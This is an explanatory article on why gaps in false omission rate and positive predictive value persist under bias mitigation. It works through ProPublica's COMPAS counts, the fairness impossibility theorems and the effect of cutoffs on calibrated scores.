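# Why gaps in false omission rate and predictive parity resist bias mitigation

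## What do the false omission rate and predictive parity gaps measure?

A binary classifier labels each case positive or negative. Courts, lenders, employers and hospitals use such classifiers to predict, for example, whether a defendant will be arrested again or a borrower will repay. Researchers in algorithmic fairness compare how a classifier performs across groups, most often defined by race or sex. They have also developed many bias mitigators, which are methods that change a classifier's training data, training objective or outputs to shrink a difference between groups.

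The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a positive label who turn out to have the predicted outcome. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of people with a negative label who turn out to have it. The PPV gap and the FOR gap are the differences in these shares between two groups, so they measure how much a label's meaning depends on the group. A mitigator can equalize how often the groups receive the positive label, or their error rates, and still leave these gaps.

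A gap may remain after mitigation because nobody could have closed it, because the mitigator had a different target, or because the gap was too small to measure on the test data in the first place. Each explanation needs its own evidence.

### The COMPAS data

Much of the evidence comes from the COMPAS dataset. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

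The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters kept the 11,757 people scored at the pretrial stage and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. For most of the analysis, they defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The outcome therefore measures arrests, and offending only indirectly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reported an important error in how ProPublica built the two-year files.

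There are two versions of the data. ProPublica computed its error rates on 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. For its regressions it used a smaller file of 6,172 people, which is the version software packages usually distribute. The filters that produce the smaller file remove, among others, people whose COMPAS screening fell more than 30 days before or after their arrest. The fairness toolkit AIF360 reproduces these filters in its source code.

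The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is nearly the same in both files. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the figures from the larger file, 51% for 3,696 Black defendants and 39% for 2,454 white defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel) reports 52% and 39% for the smaller file.

### Reading one confusion matrix

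A confusion matrix counts people by what the classifier predicted and by what then happened. ProPublica treated every score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, so that "medium" and "high" together form the positive label. For Black defendants its counts were these:

| | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
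| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

The base rate (π) is 1,901 / 3,696, or 51.4%. The selection rate (μ) is the share of the group with the positive label, which is 2,174 / 3,696, or 58.8%.

The true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are shares of the row totals. Of the 1,901 people with a new arrest, 1,369 had the higher-risk label, a TPR of 72.0%. Of the 1,795 without a new arrest, 805 had the higher-risk label, an FPR of 44.8%. PPV and FOR are shares of the column totals. Of the 2,174 people with the higher-risk label, 1,369 had a new arrest, a PPV of 63.0%. Of the 1,522 with the low-risk label, 532 had a new arrest, a FOR of 35.0%.

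The same arithmetic on ProPublica's counts for white defendants (1,139 and 349 without a new arrest, 461 and 505 with one) gives the comparison below. The gaps are in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Quantity | Share of whom? | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | everyone in the group | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 |
| Selection rate (μ) | everyone in the group | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 |
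| TPR | people with a new arrest | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 |
| FPR | people without a new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 |
| PPV | people with the higher-risk label | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| FOR | people with the low-risk label | 35.0% | 28.8% | 6.1 |

TPR and FPR condition on the true outcome, whereas PPV and FOR condition on the predicted label. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction for error rates in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*.

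The choice of denominator can reverse which group has the higher error rate. The false alarms in these data are 805 Black and 349 white defendants. They make up 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants who stayed free of arrest, but 37% and 41% of those with the higher-risk label. The comparison also reverses for misses. COMPAS gave the low-risk label to 28% of the Black defendants who were later arrested and 48% of the white ones, but among defendants with that label, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were later arrested.

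A judge who looks at a risk score before trial knows the defendant's label but not the outcome. PPV and FOR are useful to the judge because they measure how likely reoffending is given each label. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to ask about the FPR, the chance that someone like them gets the higher-risk label.

The quantities also respond differently to a mitigator. The data fix the number of people with a new arrest, so moving a person from one label to the other changes only the numerator of TPR or FPR. The same move changes the denominators of both PPV and FOR, because it changes how many people have each label. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) describes selection rates as linear in a classifier's TPR and FPR, and PPV and FOR as linear fractional, meaning one linear expression divided by another. PPV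 is also undefined for a group in which nobody has the positive label, and FOR is undefined for a group in which everybody has it.

### The criteria and their names

Most group fairness criteria require one or two of these quantities to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, or independence, requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds, or separation, requires equal TPRs and equal FPRs. Sufficiency requires equal PPVs and equal FORs, so that a given prediction implies the same probability of the outcome in every group. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS violates all three criteria, but it comes much closer to meeting sufficiency than the other two. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier generally cannot meet more than one of the three.

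"Predictive parity" has two meanings. Chouldechova uses it for equal PPV alone, as do Jiang and Dobriban, who list FOR parity as a separate criterion. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require both equal PPV and equal FOR. Here, "predictive parity" means equal PPV, and "sufficiency" means equal PPV and equal FOR together. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, list two other names for sufficiency, "conditional use accuracy equality" and "overall predictive parity".

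Some authors use the complements of these rates instead. The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is 1 − FOR. ProPublica, for instance, published NPVs of 0.65 and 0.71, which differ by the same six points as the FORs above, with the sign reversed.

Calibration is a property of the score before anyone applies a cutoff. A score is groupwise calibrated if, among people in any group who receive score s, a share s has the outcome. COMPAS deciles cannot meet this definition because a score of 7 is not a probability. Researchers instead test COMPAS for the looser condition in Chouldechova's definition, that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Replacing each decile with the arrest rate observed at that decile makes a score that meets the looser condition meet the stricter one too. Predictive parity differs from both conditions because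 it concerns everyone above a cutoff at once.

### Which outcome counts as positive

All the figures so far treat a new arrest as the positive class, but not everyone follows this convention. If "will not reoffend" is the positive class instead, PPV becomes the share of people with the low-risk label who had no new arrest, which is 1 − FOR in the original coding. The new FOR is 1 − the original PPV. The two gaps therefore swap places and change sign.

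The best-known fairness toolkit, the open-source Python package AIF360, uses this reversed coding. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the package, which organises its data around a "favorable" label, meaning an outcome that gives the recipient an advantage, such as not being arrested. The documentation for its COMPAS loader lists label 0, no recidivism, as the favorable class, and a newer loader does the same under the name "Survived". The metric functions treat the favorable label as the positive class when they count true and false positives.

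On ProPublica's counts, AIF360's formulas give a PPV difference (Black minus white) of −6.1 points and a FOR difference of −3.8 points. In the coding used here, the PPV gap is 3.8 points and the FOR gap is 6.1, because AIF360 treats not reoffending as the positive outcome by default. A study that uses those defaults on COMPAS and reports that a mitigator widened the "PPV difference" has therefore measured a wider gap for the low-risk label. The R package fairmodels does the opposite and codes future recidivism as 1, according to its documentation page *Modified COMPAS dataset*. The groups can also differ, because AIF360's original loader compares white defendants with everyone else, not only with Black defendants.

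Reversing the coding affects the paired criteria less. Under either coding, the selection rate gap has the same size, equalized odds constrains the same two error rates, and sufficiency constrains the same two predictive values. AIF360 also provides the average of the PPV difference and the FOR difference. Its size doesn't change with the coding either, but the average keeps the signs of the differences, so a PPV gap of 5 points in one direction and a FOR gap of 5 points in the other would average to zero.

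### The 2016 dispute

In a 2016 article, ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based largely on the rows of the confusion matrix. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants received the higher-risk label, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants received the low-risk label, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and later recidivism.

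Northpointe replied, in a report by Dieterich and colleagues, that these were the wrong rates to compare. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary of the reply, the company held that PPV and FOR were the appropriate measures for a recidivism scale and that COMPAS satisfied parity in both. ProPublica's tables already showed that the higher-risk label had a PPV of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

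Flores and colleagues made a related case from calibration. They objected to splitting a three-band scale into two, and compared arrest rates within each band:

| COMPAS band | White defendants arrested again | Black defendants arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They also compared how well the score ranked people. The probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. In a logistic regression, each extra point on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a new arrest by about 1.3. Race was not a statistically significant predictor once the model included the score, and the effect of the score did not differ significantly by race. They did not consider the higher average score for Black defendants a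 sign of bias, because Black defendants also had a higher arrest rate.

The two sides largely agreed on the counts, and raising the cutoff does not settle their dispute. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants who had no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk, although the arrest rates within the high band differ by only two percentage points in the table above.

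However, the defence of COMPAS is stronger for the higher-risk label than for the low-risk one. The low band is exactly the group below ProPublica's cutoff, so its rates of 29% for white defendants and 35% for Black defendants are the two false omission rates. They differ by about a fifth of the white rate. Flores and colleagues called the rates across the bands "somewhat similar". For violent arrests, which COMPAS scores on a separate scale, their table shows a wider difference in the high band, where 38% of white and 47% of Black defendants were arrested.

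### Where mitigators intervene

The dispute gave researchers a standard test case for mitigators, which fall into three families. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the model's objective or structure during training. Post-processing changes the finished model's decisions without changing the model, using only the scores and group membership. For example, it can apply group-specific thresholds, which are score cutoffs that may differ between groups.

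Any of the three could in principle target PPV or FOR, but early work mostly targeted other metrics. Zafar and colleagues included gaps in the false discovery and false omission rates in their definition of unfairness, but built their in-processing method for overall error, FPR and FNR (the false negative rate, 1 − TPR). They left the other two rates to future work because they were computationally difficult to handle.

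## How do unequal base rates limit what can be equalized?

Before any mitigator runs, unequal base rates already restrict which gaps it can close. The restriction comes from counting. Everyone in a group who has the outcome received either the positive label or the negative one. Those with the positive label make up a share μ × PPV of the group, and those with the negative label a share (1 − μ) × FOR. Together they are the base rate:

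π = μ·PPV + (1 − μ)·FOR

Benger and Ligett start their analysis from this identity, which holds in every group for every classifier that uses both labels. In ProPublica's counts, 58.8% of Black defendants were labeled higher risk, and 63.0% of those reoffended, or 37.0% of the whole group. The other 41.2% were labeled low risk, and 35.0% of those reoffended, or 14.4% of the whole group. The two shares add up to the base rate of 51.4%.

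A mitigator that changes only the labels can move μ, PPV and FOR, but not π. If two groups have different base rates, at least one of the other three quantities must therefore differ too. Subtracting one group's identity from the other's shows how the difference divides:

π₁ − π₂ = (average μ) × (PPV gap) + (1 − average μ) × (FOR gap) + (μ₁ − μ₂) × (average PPV − average FOR)

Each average is the midpoint of the two groups' values. On COMPAS, the base-rate gap of 12.1 points consists of 1.8 points from the PPV gap, 3.3 from the FOR gap and 7.0 from the difference in selection rates. The predictive gaps are this small because COMPAS labels a much larger share of Black defendants as higher-risk.

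### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity removes the last term, because μ₁ = μ₂. What remains is:

π₁ − π₂ = μ × (PPV gap) + (1 − μ) × (FOR gap)

When both groups have the same selection rate, the weighted average of the PPV and FOR gaps equals the base-rate gap. At a given selection rate, narrowing one gap therefore widens the other. COMPAS gives the higher-risk label to 49% of Black and white defendants taken together. If it gave the label to 49% of each group, closing the PPV gap would leave a FOR gap of 23.8 points, and closing the FOR gap would leave a PPV gap of 24.5 points. If the two gaps were equal, each would be 12.1 points. The current PPV gap is 3.8 points and the FOR gap is 6.1 points, so a mitigator that equalized selection rates on these data would make at least one of them much wider.

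When both groups have the same selection rate μ, each one-point reduction in the PPV gap adds μ / (1 − μ) points to the FOR gap. That is a quarter of a point when 20% of each group receives the positive label and four points when 80% does.

Benger and Ligett describe the same constraint geometrically. On a graph of FOR against PPV, all classifiers with selection rate μ for a group with base rate π lie on a straight line through (π, π) with slope −μ / (1 − μ). If two groups have the same selection rate but different base rates, their lines are parallel and never meet, so no classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and sufficiency. Even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity in this case, because it selects each group at its base rate.

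### Equal error rates

For equalized odds, it helps to work with odds instead of probabilities. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). Among people with the positive label, those with the outcome make up π × TPR of the group, and those without it make up (1 − π) × FPR. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of PPV, and the same step for the negative label gives the odds of FOR:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

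FOR / (1 − FOR) = π / (1 − π) × (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The last factor in each line is a likelihood ratio, which measures how far the label shifts the odds away from the base rate. Equalized odds makes each likelihood ratio the same in both groups, so only the base-rate odds can differ. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the groups' log-odds of PPV differ by exactly as much as their base-rate log-odds. The same holds for FOR.

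Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With the outcome | 500 | 400 |
| With the outcome and a positive label | 300 | 240 |
| Without the outcome | 500 | 600 |
| Without the outcome but with a positive label | 150 | 180 |
| PPV | 300 / 450 = 0.667 | 240 / 420 = 0.571 |
| FOR | 200 / 550 = 0.364 | 160 / 580 = 0.276 |

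The base-rate odds are 1 and 0.667, a ratio of 1.5. The PPV odds are 2 and 1.333, and the FOR odds are 0.571 and 0.381, so both also have a ratio of 1.5, or a log-odds difference of 0.405. The PPV gap is 9.5 percentage points and the FOR gap is 8.8.

Although the base rates fix the difference in log-odds, the gaps in percentage points also depend on how accurate the classifier is and how common the outcome is. With a more accurate classifier (a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1), the same two groups would have a PPV gap of 4.3 points and a FOR gap of 3.1 points. If the base rates were 10% and 5%, that classifier would have PPVs of 50% and 32%. This 18-point gap is more than three times the base-rate gap, while the FOR gap would be only 0.6 points.

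The formulas also predict that equalizing odds at COMPAS's overall rates, a TPR of 62.6% and an FPR of 32.3%, would widen the PPV gap to 11.5 points and the FOR gap to 10.5 points. The current gaps are narrower because COMPAS's labels are not equally strong evidence of reoffending in each group. ProPublica calculated a likelihood ratio for the higher-risk label of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The base-rate odds of reoffending are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, but the weaker label offsets most of this difference, so among defendants labeled higher-risk, the odds are only 1.18 times as high.

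### Men and women in COMPAS

COMPAS comes close to equalized odds between men and women. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, split ProPublica's 7,214 defendants by sex and kept the cutoff between scores of 4 and 5. Downey's counts give these rates:

| Quantity | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | 47.3% | 35.7% | 11.6 |
| Selection rate (μ) | 46.8% | 42.4% | 4.5 |
| TPR | 62.9% | 60.8% | 2.1 |
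| FPR | 32.4% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| PPV | 63.5% | 51.3% | 12.3 |
| FOR | 33.0% | 24.3% | 8.8 |

If women had the same error rates as men, the odds formulas would give them a PPV of 51.9% and an FOR of 23.4%. The observed values are within one percentage point of these, so the difference in base rates accounts for nearly all of both gaps.

The comparison by race uses the same scores and cutoff and has a base-rate gap of about the same size, but the gap breaks down differently. Between men and women, differences in PPV and FOR account for 10.3 points of the 11.6-point base-rate gap, and the difference in selection rates accounts for the rest. Between Black and white defendants, differences in PPV and FOR account for only 5.1 of 12.1 points. Downey points out that COMPAS is therefore fair to women by the standard ProPublica applied to race, but unfair to them by the standard COMPAS's defenders applied.

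The gap between men and women comes partly from the scores themselves, not only from the cutoff. At every score, women were less likely than men to face a new charge, and Downey estimates that women received scores one to two points higher than men with the same actual risk. ProPublica had also noticed this, estimating that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offers a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A score that predicted equally well for both sexes at each level could narrow the predictive gaps, but the difference in error rates would then grow.

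### Equal predictive values

Sufficiency sets both predictive gaps to zero, which leaves only the selection rates to absorb the difference in base rates:

μ₁ − μ₂ = (π₁ − π₂) / (PPV − FOR)

Across all defendants, COMPAS has a PPV of 61% and a FOR of 31%. For both racial groups to have those values, their selection rates would have to differ by 40 percentage points, compared with 24 now. For men and women, the gap would have to be 39 points.

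Downey's attempt to equalize predictive values by sex gives a similar figure. By interpolating between scores, Downey found that men would need a cutoff of about 3.4 and women one of about 6.8. The FPR would then be 39% for men and 9% for women. Among people who later reoffended, 31% of men and 74% of women would be labelled low risk. These rates imply that 53% of men and 15% of women would receive the higher-risk label, a difference of 38 percentage points.

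PPV − FOR cannot exceed 1, so under sufficiency the selection rates differ by at least as much as the base rates. A group's selection rate is FPR + π × (TPR − FPR), so under equalized odds the selection-rate gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, a result Smola and Smola (2026) also derive in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Since TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1 either, equalized odds makes the selection-rate gap no larger than the base-rate gap. At the overall COMPAS error rates, it would put the selection rates of Black and white defendants 3.7 percentage points apart.

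A classifier that satisfied both criteria would need one selection-rate gap to fit both formulas. When base rates differ, this requires (TPR − FPR) × (PPV − FOR) = 1. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, and the classifier must be perfect. (The only other solution is a classifier that is always wrong, which becomes perfect once its labels are swapped.)

### The impossibility theorems

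Chouldechova reached a similar result from the formula for PPV, rearranged to put the false positive rate on its own:

FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the ratio of FPR to TPR must differ between them. On COMPAS, exact predictive parity with equal TPRs would make the FPR 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova concluded that the unequal error rates ProPublica found were no coincidence, because some imbalance must appear at any cutoff where COMPAS satisfies predictive parity.

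Because this result concerns PPV alone, it has more exceptions than perfect prediction. Smola and Smola give the exact exceptions: equal error rates and equal PPV can coexist if the classifier has no true positives or no false positives. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example kept its TPR of 0.6 but had no false positives. Its PPV would be 100% in both groups, whatever their base rates. Its FOR would still be 28.6% in one group and 21.1% in the other, so it would satisfy predictive parity but not sufficiency.

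Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general theorem about scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

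The proof starts from calibration, which makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, π. Within a group, let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Then (1 − π)x + πy = π, which rearranges to x = π / (1 − π) × (1 − y). The last two conditions require both groups to share the same x and y. If the base rates differ, the two groups' equations have only one common solution, x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

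*On Fairness and Calibration (2017)* shows this graphically, with x as a generalized false positive rate and 1 − y as a generalized false negative rate. The calibrated scores for a group lie on a line through the origin whose slope depends on the group's base rate, and better scores lie closer to the origin. The lines for groups with different base rates cross only at the origin, where there are no errors.

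The theorem covers binary classifiers too, since PPV and FOR can serve as the scores for the two labels. It applies however the scores were produced, including by human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the true probability of the outcome is known for every combination of characteristics, so more data or a better algorithm cannot remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect.

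When base rates are equal, the conflict disappears. It follows from the odds formulas that any classifier with equal error rates across groups then also has equal PPVs and FORs, so equalized odds implies sufficiency.

### Sharper versions of the result

Smola and Smola combine the conflicts into one theorem about the three main criteria. When base rates differ, each pair leaves very little:

| Criteria required together | What can satisfy them |
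|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only predictions unrelated to the outcome |
| Equalized odds and sufficiency | Only perfect predictions |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | Nothing |

An example from *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the first row. A hypothetical bank screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 33% would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 10% would. In each group, the bank's classifier selects 30% of the applicants who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. This satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, but selection is unrelated to repayment within each group. Of the selected applicants, 33% of the experienced workers and 10% of the young workers would repay on time, so the PPV gap equals the base-rate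 gap.

Smola and Smola also calculate the loss of accuracy. A classifier with equal selection rates and equal error rates must be wrong at least as often as the rarer outcome occurs. For Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, that means being wrong at least 47% of the time, compared with 35% for COMPAS itself.

Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, note that the conflict in the second row is certain when every combination of outcome, group and prediction can occur, but has a few non-trivial exceptions otherwise. For a binary outcome and two groups, Smola and Smola prove that perfect prediction is the only exception.

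These theorems show that some gap must exist, but not which group will have the higher rate. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) settles this under two extra assumptions. The first is that a given score implies the same risk in both groups, and that risk rises with the score. The second is that the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. For any cutoff that gives both labels to some people in each group, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, TPR and FPR, and its PPV and FOR are at least as high as the other group's. Camp found that COMPAS scores approximately meet both assumptions for Black and white defendants, and all five gaps in ProPublica's counts are in the predicted direction.

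Camp also sets a minimum for the disparity in error rates. Either the ratio of the groups' false negative rates is at least the ratio of their base rates, or the ratio of their false positive rates is at least the ratio of their shares of people without the outcome. ProPublica's counts meet both conditions, with a false negative ratio of 1.71, above the threshold of 1.31, and a false positive ratio of 1.91, above the threshold of 1.25.

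### Two ways around the theorems

One way to avoid the conflict is to apply the two criteria to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness (2020)* requires calibration from the score and equal error rates from the decisions based on it. These requirements can be compatible because the theorem rules out only a single output that meets both. The PPV and FOR gaps remain, however. Because the decisions have equal error rates, the odds formulas apply to them, and their predictive values still differ whenever the base rates do.

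The other way is to change the base rates. The theorems assume these are fixed, but Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people who adjust their behaviour to the consequences of being labelled. In their model, an institution first randomizes some decisions to equalize error rates. It then changes the penalties or rewards attached to each label until both groups behave alike. With base rates and error rates both equal, the two groups' confusion matrices are proportional, so both predictive gaps close.

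The drawback is that the same label may carry a heavier penalty or a smaller reward in one group than in the other. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that scale with income, and show that equal consequences are only sometimes compatible with the other criteria. Their solution also requires an institution that controls the stakes and people who respond to them. A mitigator applied to a fixed dataset such as COMPAS has neither, so it must use the base rates in the file, even though Barenstein showed that ProPublica's processing error made those rates artificially high.

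## Why does a calibrated score not give equal predictive values once a threshold is applied?

Most classifiers compute a score and then turn it into a label by comparing it with a cutoff. Even if the score is calibrated within each group, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of the outcome in every group, the label generally doesn't have the same predictive value in every group. This is because one label covers many different scores, and the groups can have those scores in different proportions.

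### Predictive values as average scores

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) proved that when a score is groupwise calibrated, a group's PPV is the average score of its members with the positive label, and its FOR is the average score of its members with the negative label. Suppose 10 people with the positive label score 0.8 and 30 score 0.6. Calibration implies that 8 of the 10 and 18 of the 30 have the outcome, so the PPV is 26/40, or 65%, which is also the average score of the 40 people. The proof requires the label to depend only on the score, the group and possibly chance, so that the label adds no information about the outcome beyond the score.

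Calibration fixes only a group's average score, which must equal the group's base rate, but PPV and FOR depend on how scores are distributed on each side of the cutoff. For example, a score that assigns everyone their group's base rate is calibrated, even though it does not distinguish between members of the same group.

A shared cutoff t limits both gaps. Everyone labeled positive has a score of at least t, so both groups' PPVs lie between t and the highest score. Similarly, both FORs lie between the lowest score and t. A high cutoff therefore keeps the PPV gap small, but it also labels nearly everyone negative, which brings each group's FOR close to its base rate. A low cutoff keeps the FOR gap small, but the PPV gap then approaches the base-rate gap.

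Real scores are only approximately calibrated. Benger and Ligett show that if a group's outcome rate at every score is within ε of that score, then its PPV is within ε of its average score above the threshold, and its FOR is within ε of its average score below it. Miscalibration can therefore add at most 2ε to either gap between groups. Any gap beyond that comes from differences in how the groups' scores are distributed.

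### A three-score example

Suppose a calibrated score takes only the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and two groups of 1,000 people have these scores:

| Score | Group A | Group A with the outcome | Group B | Group B with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 200 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 1,000 | 410 |

Each score means exactly the same in both groups. There are two places to put a shared cutoff:

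| Scores with the positive label | PPV, group A | PPV, group B | FOR, group A | FOR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 65% | 62% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 only | 80% | 80% | 40% | 31% |

With the lower cutoff, everyone with the negative label has a score of 0.2, so the FORs are equal. People with the positive label have one of two scores. Half of those in group A have the higher score, compared with 40% in group B, so the PPVs differ by 3 points. With the higher cutoff, everyone with the positive label has the same score, so the PPVs are equal. People with the negative label now have one of two scores, and the FORs differ by about 9 points.

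The base rates here are 56% and 41%, but a gap can appear even when base rates are equal. Suppose 40% of one group have a score of 0.2, 20% have 0.5 and 40% have 0.8, while in another group the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. Both base rates are 50%. With the lower cutoff, the first group's PPV is 70% and the second's is 53%, because most people with the positive label in the second group have a score of 0.5. Canetti and colleagues use a similar pair of groups, one with scores spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and one with scores concentrated around 0.5.

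### What a single cutoff can equalize

The equal values in the example follow from a general result that Canetti and colleagues prove. If every score that occurs in one group also occurs in the other, giving the positive label only to people with the highest score equalizes PPV, and giving the negative label only to people with the lowest score equalizes FOR. Neither rule is much use in practice when the score has many values, because almost everyone then gets the same label.

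They also prove that there are calibrated scores for which no other shared cutoff equalizes PPV. In their construction, the score has ten values. One group has equal numbers of people at each value, while in the other the number of people rises in proportion to the score. If the values are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, the PPVs are:

| Lowest score with the positive label | PPV, even group | PPV, rising group |
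|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

This result shows that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, although some calibrated scores satisfy it at an intermediate cutoff. For continuous scores, the exception at the top also disappears, because almost nobody has exactly the highest score.

A shared cutoff would equalize both predictive values and both error rates if the two groups had identical distributions of calibrated scores. The distributions can be identical only if the groups have equal base rates.

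There is still a good reason to use one cutoff. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) considers a judge who weighs the cost of detaining a defendant against the benefit of preventing a crime. If both are the same for every defendant, the best rule is to detain those whose risk exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. If the benefit is twice the cost, for example, the cutoff is 50%. This rule holds all defendants to the same standard, but the average risk of those it detains can differ between groups.

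Researchers who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. A common test for bias in lending or policing compares success rates among the people selected (their PPVs), such as borrowers' repayment rates, to see whether one group faces a stricter cutoff. The outcomes of people just above the cutoff would show this, but the success rate also includes everyone far above it. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can make the test misleading in practice.

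### Why other criteria survive a cutoff

By contrast, Benger and Ligett point out that if a score satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, any label based on the score alone does too. For a score, demographic parity means that both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the same share of each group lies above any cutoff. Equalized odds means that the distributions match among people with the outcome and among people without it, so the shares above the cutoff, which are the TPR and the FPR, also match.

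Calibration concerns outcomes among people with the same score, but a cutoff pools people with different scores, in proportions that depend on the group. According to Canetti and colleagues, converting the score to a label loses information in different ways for the two groups, so group membership becomes relevant again. In the three-score example, someone with a score of 0.5 has a 50% chance of the outcome in either group. If we know only that the person has a positive label under the lower cutoff, the chance is 65% in group A and 62% in group B. Chouldechova notes an exception when the score has only two values. The cutoff then pools no different scores, so a calibrated score satisfies predictive parity.

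When base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score satisfies neither criterion. A developer who wants equal error rates must therefore adjust decisions differently for each group, which can widen the predictive gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the score is calibrated by construction and the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%. At a shared cutoff of 0.50, the PPVs are 73.1% and 68.5%, but the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 raises its FPR to 26.9% and brings the false negative rates within two points. These rates imply that the second group's PPV falls to about 54%. The PPV gap therefore grows from about 5 points to 19, and the FOR gap from about 8 points to 14.

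### COMPAS at different cutoffs

Chouldechova plotted the PPV of COMPAS for Black and white defendants at every possible cutoff, with scores above the cutoff labelled higher-risk. At a cutoff of 0, everyone has the higher-risk label, so the PPV gap equals the base-rate gap of 12.1 points. Chouldechova found approximate predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above. As the cutoff rises, however, each group's FOR moves towards its base rate, so parity in PPV at high cutoffs is weak evidence that the low-risk label is equally reliable for both groups.

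Baumann and colleagues show this trade-off with a model of their own. They trained a logistic regression on ProPublica's data to predict recidivism, with an accuracy of 69%, and compared white defendants with all others. The base rates were 40% and 49%. They then calculated the best shared cutoff for three views of how bad each error is. If wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the cutoff is 0.50. Making the penalty for wrongful detention ten times as large raises it to 0.85, and doing the same for wrongful release lowers it to 0.15. With no fairness constraint, the results were:

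| Cutoff | PPV, white | PPV, others | FOR, white | FOR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 42% | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 65% | 68% | 30% | 34% |
| 0.85 | 92% | 92% | 38% | 46% |

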